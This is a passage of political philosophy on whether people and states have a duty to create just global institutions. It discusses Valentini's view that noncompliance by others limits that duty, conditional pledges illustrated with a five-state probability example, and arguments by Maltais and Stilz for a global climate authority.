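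The institution must also be acceptable, which can be hard to reconcile with being effective. A body with enough power to protect people's rights may also have enough power to violate them, which is why Buchanan requires rulers to respect rights in the way they protect them. A body with very little power may be safe but ineffective. If every available design is too dangerous or too weak, nobody has a duty to build one, although people may still have a duty to look for a better design.

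What counts as a reasonable burden is as uncertain here as it is in Rawls. Waldron adopts Rawls's statement without making the limit more exact, and Buchanan says only that the burden must not be excessive. Kant mentions no limit for individuals, probably because he thought nobody could reasonably prefer to remain without law. For governments, the burden includes money, some loss of control, and the risk that the institution will make bad decisions. A fair comparison must also count what other people already lose because the institution does not exist. A rich country may lose some independence by accepting inspectors from a health agency, but without the agency, people in a poorer country may die because nobody reported an outbreak in time.

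## What the duty demands when others do not cooperate

The cost of a global institution to each founder, and whether the founders can build it at all, depend on how many others are willing to help. If every rich country contributed to a global health fund, each might have to give very little. If half of them refuse, the others must pay more or do without the fund. If nearly all refuse, a country that pays anyway may achieve nothing. Valentini argues that the natural duty of justice becomes less demanding as more people fail to comply with it. If she is right, the duty is least demanding when few people comply, which is also when people most need new institutions.

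### Valentini's argument

Valentini assumes for the sake of argument that cosmopolitans are right about what a just world would look like. Her argument has these main steps:

1. Building just institutions takes many people or countries, so they share the duty to do it, and each has a fair share.
2. Justice requires only what others have a right to demand. Unless a special role or agreement requires more, others have a right to demand only a fair share.
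3. Justice does not require a fair share that would foreseeably achieve nothing because others will not do theirs.
4. Where institutions are very unjust or missing, we should expect many people not to do their share.
5. So in these situations the natural duty of justice requires little, and most of what people should still do for the victims is a matter of beneficence, which gives the victims no right to demand it.

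Valentini illustrates the second step by supposing that Denmark fails to contribute its fair share, measured as a portion of its GDP, to creating just global institutions. The United States could complete the work and save many lives by doing a little more than its own share. Most people would think the United States owes this to the people in danger, but Valentini thinks they have a claim only against Denmark. In her view, the United States may well have a duty to step in, and the people it helps should be grateful to it.

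Valentini's reason comes from how organisations assign work. She describes a university where contracts give each staff member a rigid set of tasks, so students miss classes when a lecturer is away. All the staff should help to change the contracts, but 30 per cent do nothing. The other 70 per cent could still get the reform through with some extra effort. If they don't make that effort, she thinks the students may complain about the university and the 30 per cent, but not about the 70 per cent. In a university where everyone understands that colleagues cover for one another, the students could also complain about a lecturer who refused to cover for a colleague.

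Valentini applies the same reasoning to states. A country whose idea of citizenship stresses civic virtue may expect its citizens to do more when others default, while a country that stresses private life may not. Countries have no comparable role in a global organisation for securing justice, because no such organisation exists. They belong to the United Nations, but many of its members are hostile to one another, and she finds it far-fetched that membership includes a duty to do other members' work.

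For the third step, Valentini imagines a small country that sets aside much of its budget for new global authorities and postpones repairs to its own infrastructure. The other countries had agreed to take part but pull out, and the money is wasted. She thinks it would be inefficient and unfair to require a country to do this when the failure is obvious in advance.

In her view, people are released from the duty only if failure is foreseeable with a high degree of certainty, not merely because they doubt that their efforts will work. She adds that, unless it is clearly pointless, they should signal that they are willing to do their share, because otherwise each may conclude from the others' silence that nobody will cooperate. People who are partly responsible for an injustice may have to campaign against it even without hope of success, if this is the most credible way to express regret.

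People released from a costly duty of justice have more left to give. Valentini's example is John, a shopkeeper who would have put off refurbishing his shop so that he could support reforms in Britain. If the reforms are hopeless, he keeps the money he would have spent on them. Giving about two hundred pounds to charity would otherwise have been a considerable sacrifice for him, but now he can afford to give more, and Valentini thinks he should.

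### Whether victims have a right to more than fair shares

*Taking up the slack* means doing more than one's fair share because others have done less than theirs. Valentini agrees that people often ought to do this, and denies only that the victims normally have a right to it.

David Miller, whose view Valentini discusses, imagines five people drowning in a lake and five bystanders who could rescue them. He thinks justice requires each bystander to save one person. If one bystander walks away, any duty the others have to save the fifth person is humanitarian. Valentini reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, and notes that Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska reach different ones. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, also argues against Miller that people must take up the slack. Finley adds that a person who fails to contribute wrongs both the people they fail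 to help and the people who do the work in their place, and calls the second wrong "burden dumping".

Finley's distinction helps show that a rescuer who has to go back into the water has a complaint against the bystander who left, but not against the person who is still drowning. The unfairness of the extra work gives the bystander a reason to make up for it later, but it does not cancel the drowning person's claim to help. Similarly, the United States could pay Denmark's share now and demand the money from Denmark afterwards.

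Valentini's argument does not depend on this unfairness, however. High stakes make a duty weightier, but she thinks they don't determine whether it is owed to anyone. Only some further relation, such as a contract or a role, can create a right to more than a fair share. The general point is sound, since a rich person may have a strong reason to pay for medical research without any particular patient having a right to the money.

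But Valentini thinks the world's poor have a claim against Denmark if it does not contribute its fair share, even though Denmark has no contract with them and no role in a global institution. If they can have a right to Denmark's share without any such relation, it is unclear why they need one to have a right to slightly more from the United States.

Valentini might answer that the poor have a single claim against all countries together, and that a fair share is one country's part of it. This would not explain why the other parts must stay the same when one country fails to do its part. If two people borrow money jointly and one disappears, the lender can often demand the whole sum from the other, who may then try to recover the missing borrower's share. Valentini treats the duty to build institutions like a set of separate debts, and she needs an argument that it is not a joint one.

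Critics of fixed shares also point out that other people's wrongdoing already affects how much each of us should do. If an unjust war doubles the number of people who need a refugee agency, no country may cut its contribution on the ground that the war should never have happened. It would be odd if the aggressor's wrong could increase other countries' shares but Denmark's refusal to pay could not. Defenders of fixed shares can reply that the aggressor creates a need while Denmark only fails to meet one. Yet in both cases someone else is mainly to blame, and people remain without help that others could give.

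Miller's position may leave room for a complaint against those who have done their share. Owen (2018) says that, on Miller's view, refugees' main complaint is against the countries that did too little. On this reading, they can also have a secondary complaint against a country that did its share but refuses to do more, if it could do more without an unreasonable burden. Owen goes further and derives a requirement to do more from the duty that all the countries hold collectively.

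The disagreement is partly about words. According to Valentini, Michael Kates thinks that fairness never obliges us to do the share of those who do not cooperate, but that the natural duty of mutual aid may oblige us to when people have urgent needs. Her own view is similar, except that Kates counts mutual aid as part of justice.

Valentini's second step is least convincing in the case she describes, where a little more effort would save many lives. People whose lives are in danger seem entitled to demand help from anyone who can easily give it, including those who have already helped. The step is most convincing when the need is not urgent. If countries were founding an agency to reduce the gap between comfortable societies, for example, a country that had done its part could reasonably refuse to take on Denmark's share as well.

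This claim has limits. If ten countries default, the extra burden on the others may no longer be reasonable. Countries may also default because they expect the United States to cover their share. The United States would then have good reason to put pressure on them, but letting people die to deter Denmark from defaulting would mostly harm people who are not responsible for the default.

### What follows if the duty is one of beneficence

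Valentini allows that forcing people to be beneficent can be justified, although it still wrongs them. In the lake case, others might therefore force a bystander who has already saved one person to save another. They should then apologise to the bystander, and ideally the person who walked away should pay compensation.

In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett (2022) argues that political philosophers are wrong to assume that justice generally takes priority over beneficence. In one of his examples, you are on your way to an appointment when an eccentric billionaire offers to give a million dollars to effective charities if you stop and chat. The person waiting has a right to your punctuality, and nobody has a right to the conversation, but plausibly you should stop. How much a duty matters is a separate question from whether you owe it to a particular person. A global fund that would save many lives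 could therefore matter more than many claims of justice, even if nobody had a right to it.

Barrett also gives reasons for using institutions to carry out duties of beneficence. These duties usually let people choose when and whom to help, which makes it easy to postpone helping or make excuses. Even if everyone does enough, some of the needy may receive help twice while others receive none. An institution can coordinate the help and make it harder to put off. If Barrett is right, classing a duty as one of beneficence does not weaken the case for building an institution to carry it out, and may strengthen it.

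The classification is open to question. In *Justice and Beneficence*, Gilabert defines duties of justice as duties to secure people's access to important things to which they are entitled. He thinks there is always some case for enforcing these duties, but enforcement must be feasible and not too burdensome. On this account, easy rescues of people in urgent need are a matter of justice. So is Rawls's duty to help change unjust institutions, although it is an *imperfect* duty, meaning it does not specify what each person must do or how much. A government could still enforce such a duty, for instance by requiring people to show periodically that they had fulfilled it in one of the permitted ways.

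Gilabert proposes his definition rather than reporting how people use the word, so it does not refute Valentini's narrower one. He also thinks that what one person owes can depend on what others could and should do, which leaves room for some of her conclusions. But he draws attention to *dynamic duties*, which her argument mostly leaves out. These are duties to make feasible in the future what is not feasible now. His example of such a change is the long feminist struggle to alter attitudes before countries passed laws against discrimination. An early campaigner could have foreseen that her efforts would not produce such a law in her lifetime, but it would be strange to conclude that she therefore had no duty of justice. Similarly, if too few governments support a global court today, contributing to its budget may be pointless, but trying to persuade more people that they need one may not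 be.

Relying on beneficence faces a bigger problem when nearly everyone refuses to cooperate, because beneficence requires help that works. If the small country's payment towards a global authority would be wasted, the country should spend the money on clinics abroad instead. John, too, gives his money to a charity rather than to the hopeless campaign for reform. Beneficence can therefore require much of the help that justice no longer requires, but often not the building of institutions. It supports building in the Denmark case only because the extra contribution from the United States would complete the work. Defenders of the duty to build need another argument for cases where most countries fail to do their part.

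### Whether everyone's unwillingness can excuse everyone

In Valentini's example of widespread refusal, a boulder traps a couple in a cave while some tourists picnic outside. The tourists could easily move the boulder together, but one pushing alone would achieve nothing and might do harm. None of them is disposed to help, and they all know this. Hours later a local team frees the couple, who by then have brain damage from lack of oxygen.

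Valentini concludes that none of the tourists violated a duty to help move the boulder, because each had a duty to push only if the others did. They are not an organised group either, so there is no group to hold responsible. She thinks something similar may be true of the world's failure to build just institutions. David Estlund discusses cases with the same structure as part of what he calls the puzzle of plural obligation.

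She accepts that this conclusion is counterintuitive and agrees that the tourists are bad people. She explains how they can be bad without having violated a duty by comparing them with Jack. Jack would not save a drowning child even if it required little sacrifice, but he never comes across one. He lacks virtue, but he is not responsible for any child's death.

The tourists' case is very different from Jack's. By luck, Jack never meets anyone who needs him, so he never has a duty to rescue anyone. The tourists are sitting a few metres from people who need help, and only their own unwillingness prevents them from giving it. Each of them also contributes to the situation that supposedly excuses the rest.

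Goodin argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* that other people's unwillingness excuses you only if you would have done your part had they done theirs. If Anna, one of the tourists, offers to push and the rest stay where they are, she has an excuse. But if she would have stayed on her blanket whatever they did, she cannot appeal to their refusal, because it did not influence her. Goodin concludes that when everyone is unwilling, they cannot all excuse one another.

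Valentini could agree that Anna deserves criticism and still deny that Anna had a duty to push. If so, we need to know what Anna did wrong. Pinkert suggests an answer in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*. Under act consequentialism, the theory that people should always do whatever has the best consequences, each tourist acts rightly by staying put, since pushing alone would not help. Pinkert adds the requirement that people would also act for the best in certain other situations. A tourist who would not push even if the others were willing does not meet this requirement. If all the tourists had met it, and had known this about one another, they would have moved the boulder.

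Pinkert interprets his requirement as one of moral virtue, so his view is close to Valentini's. For the tourists, it may matter whether being unwilling violates a duty or only shows a bad character, because people cannot change their characters at will. This matters less for governments, whose willingness to join a global institution consists largely of decisions, such as instructing diplomats, passing a law that authorises payments, or making a public offer. A government can make these decisions when it chooses, so we can sensibly say it has a duty to do so.

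Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, argues that people sometimes have a reason to play their part in a worthwhile group action even when the other members are unwilling. Kant went further. In a passage about hopes for human progress, which the philosopher Andrew Chignell quotes, he wrote that he could not give up his duty as futile "as long as these doubts cannot be made quite certain".

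Kant's standard is too strict for expensive contributions, because governments can rarely be certain that a project will fail. Woodard's claim is more modest, but a reason to play one's part may be weaker than the reasons for spending the money where it will help someone. Valentini's standard is more reasonable than Kant's, but it leaves unclear what a government should do when success is possible but unlikely. The answer must depend partly on how much the institution would achieve and how much the contribution would cost.

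### An illustration with five states

In this example, which uses invented numbers, five states could found an agency that will work if at least four of them contribute. Each state that contributes loses 5 units, and a working agency would bring benefits worth 40 units in total to the people it serves. A fifth contributor would add nothing. One of the states thinks that each of the other four will contribute with probability *q*, independently of the rest.

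Its contribution is decisive only if exactly three of the other four contribute. Any one of the four might be the one that stays out, and each of these four cases has a probability of *q*³(1 − *q*), so the chance of being decisive is 4*q*³(1 − *q*).

When *q* is 0.75, this chance is about 0.42, so the expected benefit of contributing is 0.42 × 40, or about 17 units, much more than the cost of 5. When *q* is 0.2, the chance is about 0.026 and the expected benefit is about 1 unit, much less than the cost. The expected benefit equals the cost when *q* is about 0.37.

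If a state must contribute only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, it has a duty to contribute in the first case but not in the second. This supports Valentini's third step and extends it, because at a probability of 0.2 the state has no duty even though its contribution might succeed.

However, expected benefit cannot be the only test. Once *q* rises above about 0.97, the agency will almost certainly succeed without the state's help, and the expected benefit of contributing falls below 5 again. Valentini says in a note that this kind of pointlessness is no excuse. The state's share would be unnecessary only because the others had done theirs, so staying out would be free-riding.

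Now suppose the state can make a *conditional pledge*, a binding promise to contribute if at least three of the four others join. When *q* is 0.2, the chance that three or all four of them join is 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴, or about 0.027, so the expected cost is about 0.14. The expected benefit is still about 1.0, because the pledge is decisive in the same circumstances as an outright contribution.

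| | *q* = 0.75 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | 0.42 | 0.026 |
| Expected benefit | 16.9 | 1.0 |
| Expected cost of contributing outright | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of a conditional pledge | 3.7 | 0.14 |

The state therefore has good reason to pledge even when contributing outright would be wasteful. If *q* were 0.2, the pledge would be worth making even if the state lost as much as 0.8 units in negotiating and signing it. If *q* were zero, the pledge would achieve nothing, but the state would lose very little by making it, and a state can seldom know that *q* is zero before anybody has made an offer.

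A state can thus have a duty to pledge conditionally when it has no duty to contribute outright. On Valentini's own premises, this can even be a duty of justice. If the state's fair share is 5 units, the pledge never commits it to more than that, and it never has to pay for an agency that too few others support. The pledge is a firmer version of the signal she already thinks people should give.

A conditional pledge also prevents the parties from using each other's inaction as an excuse. Each tourist could truthfully say that pushing alone was useless, but that was no reason to refuse to promise to push if the others did. Likewise, a state cannot justify refusing to pledge by saying that the others may stay out, because the pledge requires nothing of it if they do.

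The example assumes that one state's decision does not influence the others. In practice, a pledge may encourage other states to join, which would make it more valuable. If each of the five states joins with a probability of 0.2, the chance that at least four join is less than 1 per cent. At a probability of 0.75, the chance is about 63 per cent. States that hold back mainly because they distrust one another may be much more willing to pledge than to pay. Conditional pledges could therefore ease the assurance problem without a sovereign, although states would still need some confidence that the others would keep their pledges.

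Pledges are less useful against free-riding. Suppose the 40 units of benefit are split equally among the five states, so that each gets 8 whether or not it has contributed. When *q* is 0.2, even a selfish state would pledge, because its own expected gain is about 0.20 and its expected cost is 0.14. When *q* is 0.75, it would not, because the gain is about 3.4 and the cost about 3.7. It would do better to wait for the others to found the agency without it. The founders could prevent such free-riding by agreeing to start the agency only if all five states join, but any one state could then block it.

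Many treaties work like conditional pledges because they take effect only when a set number of states have ratified them. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court required sixty ratifications and took effect in 2002. The governments that ratified it early did not have to pay for a court with only a handful of members. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States, have not ratified it.

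Founders therefore have to choose the threshold carefully. If it is too low, the first members, like Valentini's small country, may pay for an institution that cannot work. If it is too high, a few reluctant states can block everyone else. Counting members may also be the wrong test. The criminal court reached sixty members without the United States, Russia or China, and it has had great difficulty acting against the wishes of powerful states. If an institution depends on certain countries' money or obedience, its treaty should take effect only once those countries have joined. When a treaty contains a suitable threshold, a government gains no further protection by waiting for others to ratify first, so it cannot use their delay as an excuse for its own.

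## Problems that need a global authority: the case of climate change

Conditional pledges help states that are willing to cooperate if others do. They do much less about states that would rather leave the effort to others, and on some problems these states can undo much of what the rest achieve. One response is the *argument from necessity*: if people must secure some good, and only an authority with jurisdiction as wide as the problem can secure it, they must create that authority.

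Farmers beside a river, for example, may need one continuous flood bank. If each repairs his own stretch only when it suits him, water comes in through the gaps. Suppose the farmers owe it to one another's families not to let them drown, and only a drainage board with power over the whole bank can keep the water out. Then they have a duty to set up the board, whether or not they already share a government. The argument depends on the board being necessary, since the farmers have no duty to set one up if they can keep the bank in repair without it.

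### The natural-law version

Pope John XXIII applied this reasoning to the whole world in his encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, published in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote in the tradition of natural law, which holds that people can work out what morality requires by reasoning about human nature and needs. In this tradition, political authority exists to serve the *common good*, the conditions that allow everyone in a community to live well.

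The pope thought that governments had once been able to serve the common good of all humanity through diplomacy and treaties, but no longer could, because countries had come to depend so closely on one another and the most serious problems, above all keeping the peace, now affected the whole world. He thought the main obstacle was the equality of states rather than the ill will of governments. Since states are equals, none has the authority to settle such problems for the rest, however sincerely they all try. He concluded that the moral order itself requires a public authority whose power and reach match the problems.

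He added two restrictions. All nations must consent to the authority, because one that powerful countries imposed by force would serve their interests, or at least seem to. The authority must also follow the principle of *subsidiarity*, under which a higher body should do only what lower ones cannot do adequately.

Someone who holds the political conception could accept most of this, since Nagel also thinks that people owe everyone respect for basic human rights. The claim that only a public authority would be enough is weaker. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1963, although no such authority exists. Deterrence, arms control treaties and luck may all have contributed, and nobody knows how long they will be enough. The pope may still have been right, but claims about what is necessary to prevent a rare disaster are very hard to test.

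Requiring universal consent creates a different problem. If one government refuses, there seems to be a moral duty to create an authority that nobody may create. One can avoid the contradiction by saying that the government is wrong to refuse but that others may not force it to agree. A single bad government could then deprive everyone else of something they urgently need, which is a serious drawback of respecting its refusal.

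### Maltais's argument

Maltais makes a similar argument about climate change without relying on natural law or the cosmopolitan conception. He deliberately starts from the premises of Rawls and Nagel, because most other liberals should accept a duty to create a global authority if even these two are committed to one. He tries to show that global warming has itself widened the scope of justice:

1. People need states because some essential goods, such as security, require large numbers of people to act together, and purely voluntary cooperation would not supply them.
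2. People have a natural duty to support a state that supplies these goods justly, because others need it. They have this duty even if they never consented to the state.
3. A stable climate is also an essential good, and people all over the world are together endangering it.
4. States will not cut their emissions enough through voluntary or weakly enforced agreements.
5. So people can secure a stable climate only through an authority above states that can set and enforce climate policy.
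6. People must give some weight to the interests of future generations, and must treat people now living in other countries as their moral equals.
7. So they have a natural duty of justice to create this authority.

The authority he has in mind would have a narrow task, such as running a global carbon tax or a cap on emissions with tradable permits. He does not design it in detail.

The fourth step is a prediction about how states behave. A country that cuts its emissions pays the cost now, while the benefits are spread across the world and go mostly to people not yet born. Maltais thinks the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty when he wrote, illustrates the result. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels by 2012, and it set no targets for developing countries. A country that missed its target was supposed to make extra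 cuts in the next period, but the treaty had no procedure for enforcing this. The country could also hold out for an easy target next time, or leave the treaty.

The cost of cutting emissions was not the main obstacle. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that even its most ambitious plan would slow the growth of the world economy by only about 0.12 percentage points a year. According to Maltais, this low estimate is a reason to want a global scheme, because it assumed worldwide emissions trading and perfect implementation. The same cuts cost more if some regions or industries stay out, so the estimate does not show that states could easily afford to act voluntarily, as some people inferred.

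### Whether Rawls and Nagel must accept it

Nagel agrees that more international authority would be desirable for protecting the atmosphere, but denies that anyone has a duty to join a political order with outsiders. Maltais replies that, on Nagel's own account of the state, people must accept a legal order with whatever community is available, however arbitrary its borders. For the climate, only the whole world could provide such an order. Nagel also says that people who want justice lack clear guidance where the institutions for it are missing. Maltais finds this puzzling, since they could begin by creating those institutions. If too few people are willing to help, he considers that a moral failure, not an excuse.

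This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can have a duty to enter a new political relation, but Nagel could reasonably limit what he concedes. He could support a climate authority to protect basic rights, because drought and flooding destroy people's homes and food, and still deny that people in different countries owe one another economic equality. The authority would have to share the burdens of climate policy fairly, but it would not have to equalise incomes. Maltais's conclusion about a duty to build institutions still holds, although the resulting justice may be narrower than he suggests.

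Another obstacle is that Rawls gives weight to the independence of peoples, including some non-liberal ones. Maltais objects that Rawls appeals to moral equality when he justifies political power to the citizens of a liberal state, but appeals to existing international practice when he considers relations between peoples. If we must justify power to individuals because they are moral equals, Maltais sees no reason why their equality should stop mattering at the border. A defender of Rawls could say that independence also protects individuals, many of whom care about governing themselves with their compatriots. This is a better defence than appealing to existing practice, but it does not justify a people's freedom to make other countries uninhabitable.

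The sixth step contains two arguments. The first concerns future generations. There are well-known puzzles about what we owe them. One is the non-identity problem: different policies lead to different people being born, so someone born under a bad policy cannot say that a better one would have improved *her* life. To avoid these puzzles, Maltais assumes only that future people deserve some consideration. If serious cuts are impossible without a global authority, refusing to create one rules them out in advance, which he thinks treats future people's interests as if they hardly counted.

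This premise is modest, which is also a weakness, because it supports creating an authority that *could* cut emissions but does not require the authority to do so. Future people cannot vote, and a perfectly fair assembly of everyone now alive might choose to keep polluting. Maltais rightly says such a choice would at least be more open, but openness would not help people whose land had flooded. The argument needs the stronger and quite plausible premise that we owe future people protection from severe harm.

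The second argument concerns people alive today. According to Maltais, a country that refuses to take part is in effect deciding the world's climate policy for everyone, much as an anarchist would if he declared that the law did not apply to him. On this view, even a country that cuts its own emissions does wrong if it will not support the common authority. The comparison fits the largest emitters, whose refusal can defeat the effort. It is much less convincing for a small country that emits one thousandth of the world's total, because others can go ahead without it. If such a country has already made deep cuts, the main complaint against it is that it has set a bad example.

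### What has happened since 2008

Maltais concedes that there would be no duty to create the authority if states solved the problem without one. Much of what has happened since he wrote supports his prediction. Canada was far from meeting its Kyoto Protocol target when it announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty, and it faced no penalty. By the mid-2020s the world was emitting 40 to 50 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 2002, although the IPCC had called for emissions to fall 50 to 85 per cent below their 2000 level by 2050. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level.

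The Paris Agreement of 2015, which now guides international climate policy, has even less enforcement than Kyoto. The political theorist Anna Stilz (2024) explains in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* that each country announces its own target every five years, reports on its emissions and submits to expert review, but has no legal obligation to meet the target. The agreement relies mostly on public pressure. Stilz cites estimates that countries' pledges for 2030 would lead to about 2.5°C of warming by 2100 and their actual policies to about 2.7°C, while the agreement aims for well below 2°C. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

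These figures also suggest that cooperation without a central authority has achieved something. In 2015, forecasts based on the policies then in force were typically for around 3.5°C of warming. The improvement is valuable even though the world is missing its target, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces the eventual warming a little, whereas a single gap in the flood bank lets the river in.

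It is uncertain how much of the improvement is due to the Paris Agreement. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s, largely because some countries subsidised them and China greatly expanded production, partly for its own economic reasons. Maltais thought that hoping for clean technology that buyers would adopt out of self-interest was at least as utopian as hoping for a global authority. This now looks too pessimistic for electricity, but it was closer to the truth for steel, cement, aviation and farming, where clean alternatives are often still expensive.

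Countries can also enforce agreements without a central authority. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted its members' trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and it helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and the world has nearly stopped producing the main chemicals. This problem was easier than climate change because few companies made the chemicals and good substitutes soon appeared. In 2026 the European Union began to impose a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods, based on the emissions from making them. Stilz reports that the economist William Nordhaus has proposed a more general measure, a uniform tariff on goods from countries that refuse to take part in climate governance.

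The record therefore supports a duty to build stronger enforcement than the Paris Agreement provides, but it does not show that the enforcement must come from one authority above states. Maltais's argument also faces a problem, because if governments reject treaties with serious penalties, it is not obvious why they would create a body that could penalise them. Maltais replies that people have moral as well as selfish motives, and that an institution would let them act on the moral ones without fearing that others will undo their work. This would help with governments that hold back out of distrust, but not with those that do not care.

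Time is another difficulty. According to the IPCC report that Maltais relies on, the world had less than a decade to reverse the growth of emissions. Nobody could realistically have created a global carbon authority soon enough to meet that deadline.

The argument from necessity may be stronger for climate problems further in the future. Stilz mentions both relocating people from uninhabitable areas and *geoengineering*, which includes proposals to cool the earth by reflecting sunlight. Geoengineering might be cheap enough for one country to do alone, and it could reduce rainfall in countries that had no say in the decision. Cheaper solar panels would not solve this problem, and neither would a club of countries that had promised not to geoengineer if the country that wanted to do it was outside the club.

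### Self-determination

Even if an authority is necessary, its powers may conflict with a people's right to run its own affairs. Stilz thinks this right matters because of its value to individuals, who have an interest in avoiding *alien coercion*, meaning coercion unconnected to their own judgements and values. She voted for John Kerry in the 2004 American presidential election, but she shared a commitment with other citizens to let the constitutional winner take office. George W. Bush's victory was therefore not imposed on her in the way it would have been if a foreign army had installed him.

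Stilz works out the limits of this right by comparing peoples with individuals. An individual's freedom of religion or occupation does not include a freedom to injure others. Similarly, a people may choose between a monarchy and a republic, or between private and collective ownership of its land, but it may not destroy the conditions in which other peoples govern themselves. Rising seas may force the inhabitants of small island states to leave the places around which they have built their lives, and may leave them with no territory for a state. Stilz concludes that the high emissions of industrialised countries are not an internal matter, so a legitimate climate authority could limit them without violating those countries' self-determination.

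The comparison is persuasive about deliberate or reckless damage, but the boundary it draws is less clear than it may seem. Nearly everything a modern society does, including heating homes and producing food, causes some emissions. If a people's rightful sovereignty excludes every choice that affects the climate, it covers very little. A better view is that other peoples have a claim to a limit on a country's total emissions, but the country may normally decide for itself how to stay within that limit.

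Someone then has to set the limit. Stilz argues, much like Kant, that people who all want to do their duty will still disagree about what it is. They may disagree about whether to aim for 1.5°C or 2°C, how much more countries with high past emissions owe, and which countries are too poor to contribute. If a few powerful states settled these questions alone, they would be legislating for everyone else. She therefore thinks that peoples have a duty to create common institutions to settle these questions. The International Court of Justice took a small step in this direction in July 2025, when it advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate, but its opinion is not binding and leaves most of the numbers undecided.

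For Stilz, a climate authority is legitimate if it may make rules and impose serious penalties for breaking them, and others may not interfere with it. She gives four conditions that are together sufficient for legitimacy: the authority is needed to define and enforce cooperation that morality requires, its laws are minimally just, a qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorises it, and it leaves peoples room to organise their own societies.

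She wants the representatives to speak for peoples because an election in which every person in the world had one vote could overlook minorities. Most voters might favour a geoengineering scheme that cooled the planet but ruined farming in a few countries, and a voter in the Netherlands may know little about how it would affect the Central African Republic. A qualified majority rule could require, for instance, that most peoples in both the global North and the global South agree. This protects minorities well, but each additional requirement gives some group of states another way to block action. If there are too many requirements, the authority will be as weak as the treaties it was supposed to replace.

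### When a state may refuse

Under the traditional rule of international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano, on whose work Stilz draws, argues that states must normally consent to international institutions but may not refuse unreasonably when the institution's aim is morally required, such as avoiding an environmental catastrophe. The pope's rule, by contrast, gives every government a veto, whatever its reasons.

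There are good reasons to normally require consent. A government usually knows more than outsiders do about how a proposal would affect its people, and its freedom to refuse gives the drafters an incentive to offer fair terms. It is also often unclear which policy will work, so letting countries try different ones has some value. But these reasons do not justify requiring the consent of a government that offers no relevant objection. Stilz's example is an argument she attributes to President George H. W. Bush in 1992, that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation". She thinks this leaves out even a mention of the costs American emissions impose on others.

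Other refusals are easier to defend. Stilz says that a poor country may reasonably insist on burning coal if it needs the energy to develop and has no renewable alternative. Its refusal to stop becomes unreasonable once others offer enough help to build one. Under this test, rich countries therefore cannot call a refusal unreasonable until they have made an offer that the poorer country could fairly be expected to accept.

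The main problem with this position is deciding who judges what is reasonable. Stilz says that "reasonable cooperator states" should authorise the climate authority, and she defines these states partly by their willingness to create and obey such institutions. Alone, this definition would let the supporters of an authority discount its opponents simply because they oppose it. She partly avoids this by requiring a public process to show that an objection is unreasonable before anyone imposes penalties. The process would need judges whom the supporters do not control. It should also count disagreement about a particular target or formula as reasonable, since Stilz herself expects such disagreement among peoples who act in good faith.

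For states that still refuse, Stilz favours tariffs and trade sanctions, which put pressure on a government without replacing its rule over its own territory. The more optimistic studies she cites find that sanctions secure compliance in only about a third of cases, but she thinks sanctions can also protect the industries of cooperating countries and gradually weaken companies that oppose climate policy. Maltais does not try to show that coercing a state would be legitimate, but suspects that some trade sanctions might be legitimate and that military force would not be. Both positions are sensible, although trade sanctions work best against countries that depend on foreign markets. If an authority punished small exporters and left the largest emitters alone, it would enforce its rules mainly against the states that had done least to cause climate change.

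### How much injustice would cancel the duty

A climate authority might be effective but unfair. Some scholars expect progress to come from a small club, perhaps the United States, the European Union and China, that writes rules and penalises everyone else for breaking them. Stilz thinks the excluded peoples would have an important objection even if the rules solved the problem. She compares such a club to a military occupier who keeps order and protects human rights but gives the inhabitants no say.

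Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, explains what is wrong with well-meaning but unaccountable power. He imagines a community that returns every night to a building with a single door, which locks automatically. A man in a sealed office decides whether to press the button that opens it, and always does. Smith thinks the residents are still *dominated*, meaning subject to another's superior and arbitrary power, because they depend on the man's goodwill to get out. They would be much freer if they could vote to replace him, even if he pressed the button exactly as before.

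Smith's point applies to the present situation as well as to a climate club. The people of a low-lying island already depend on the goodwill of large emitters whom they cannot vote out. Refusing to build an authority because it would be imperfectly accountable would leave them exposed to power that is not accountable to them at all. Smith is pessimistic about every route. He argues that Kant's league, Rawls's society of peoples, a world state and networks of international bodies would each either fail to end domination or be impossible to reach without damaging the just relations that citizens of legitimate states already enjoy. He concludes that reformers may have to do wrong in the hope that success will justify it.

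This conclusion is too bleak for a body with a limited task, which can reduce domination without ending it. The duty to build should depend on how a proposed authority compares with the realistic alternatives, including waiting for a better proposal. Suppose a carbon authority gives rich countries more votes than their populations justify, but protects vulnerable countries, hears their complaints and must renegotiate the votes after ten years. Its unfairness is a reason to press for better terms, but probably not to refuse to help found it. If the same authority gave its founders permanent control and made poor countries pay for cuts that rich ones avoided, poor countries would have no duty to join. Rich countries would still have a duty to build an authority, but building this one would not fulfil it.

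Some faults cancel the duty to build a particular body, however effective it would be. No one has to help create an authority that would predictably violate basic human rights, for instance by driving people off their land to plant forests. A lack of democratic control is usually a matter of degree, and it is more serious the more power the body has and the harder its mistakes are to reverse. An agency that only publishes emissions figures needs less democratic control than one that can impose tariffs, and one that could authorise geoengineering would need a great deal. Even if Nagel is right that global justice will probably grow out of unjust institutions, founders have reason to avoid arrangements that nobody could change later.

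### Divided authority instead of a world state

If climate change requires an authority above states, that justifies only as much authority as the problem requires. It does not by itself justify a world state, even though a world state might be the most reliable solution, since it could tax every polluter and would not need to persuade anyone to stay. Similarly, someone who needs a drainage board to maintain the flood bank does not also need it to run the schools. A world state would also bring the risk of despotism that Kant feared.

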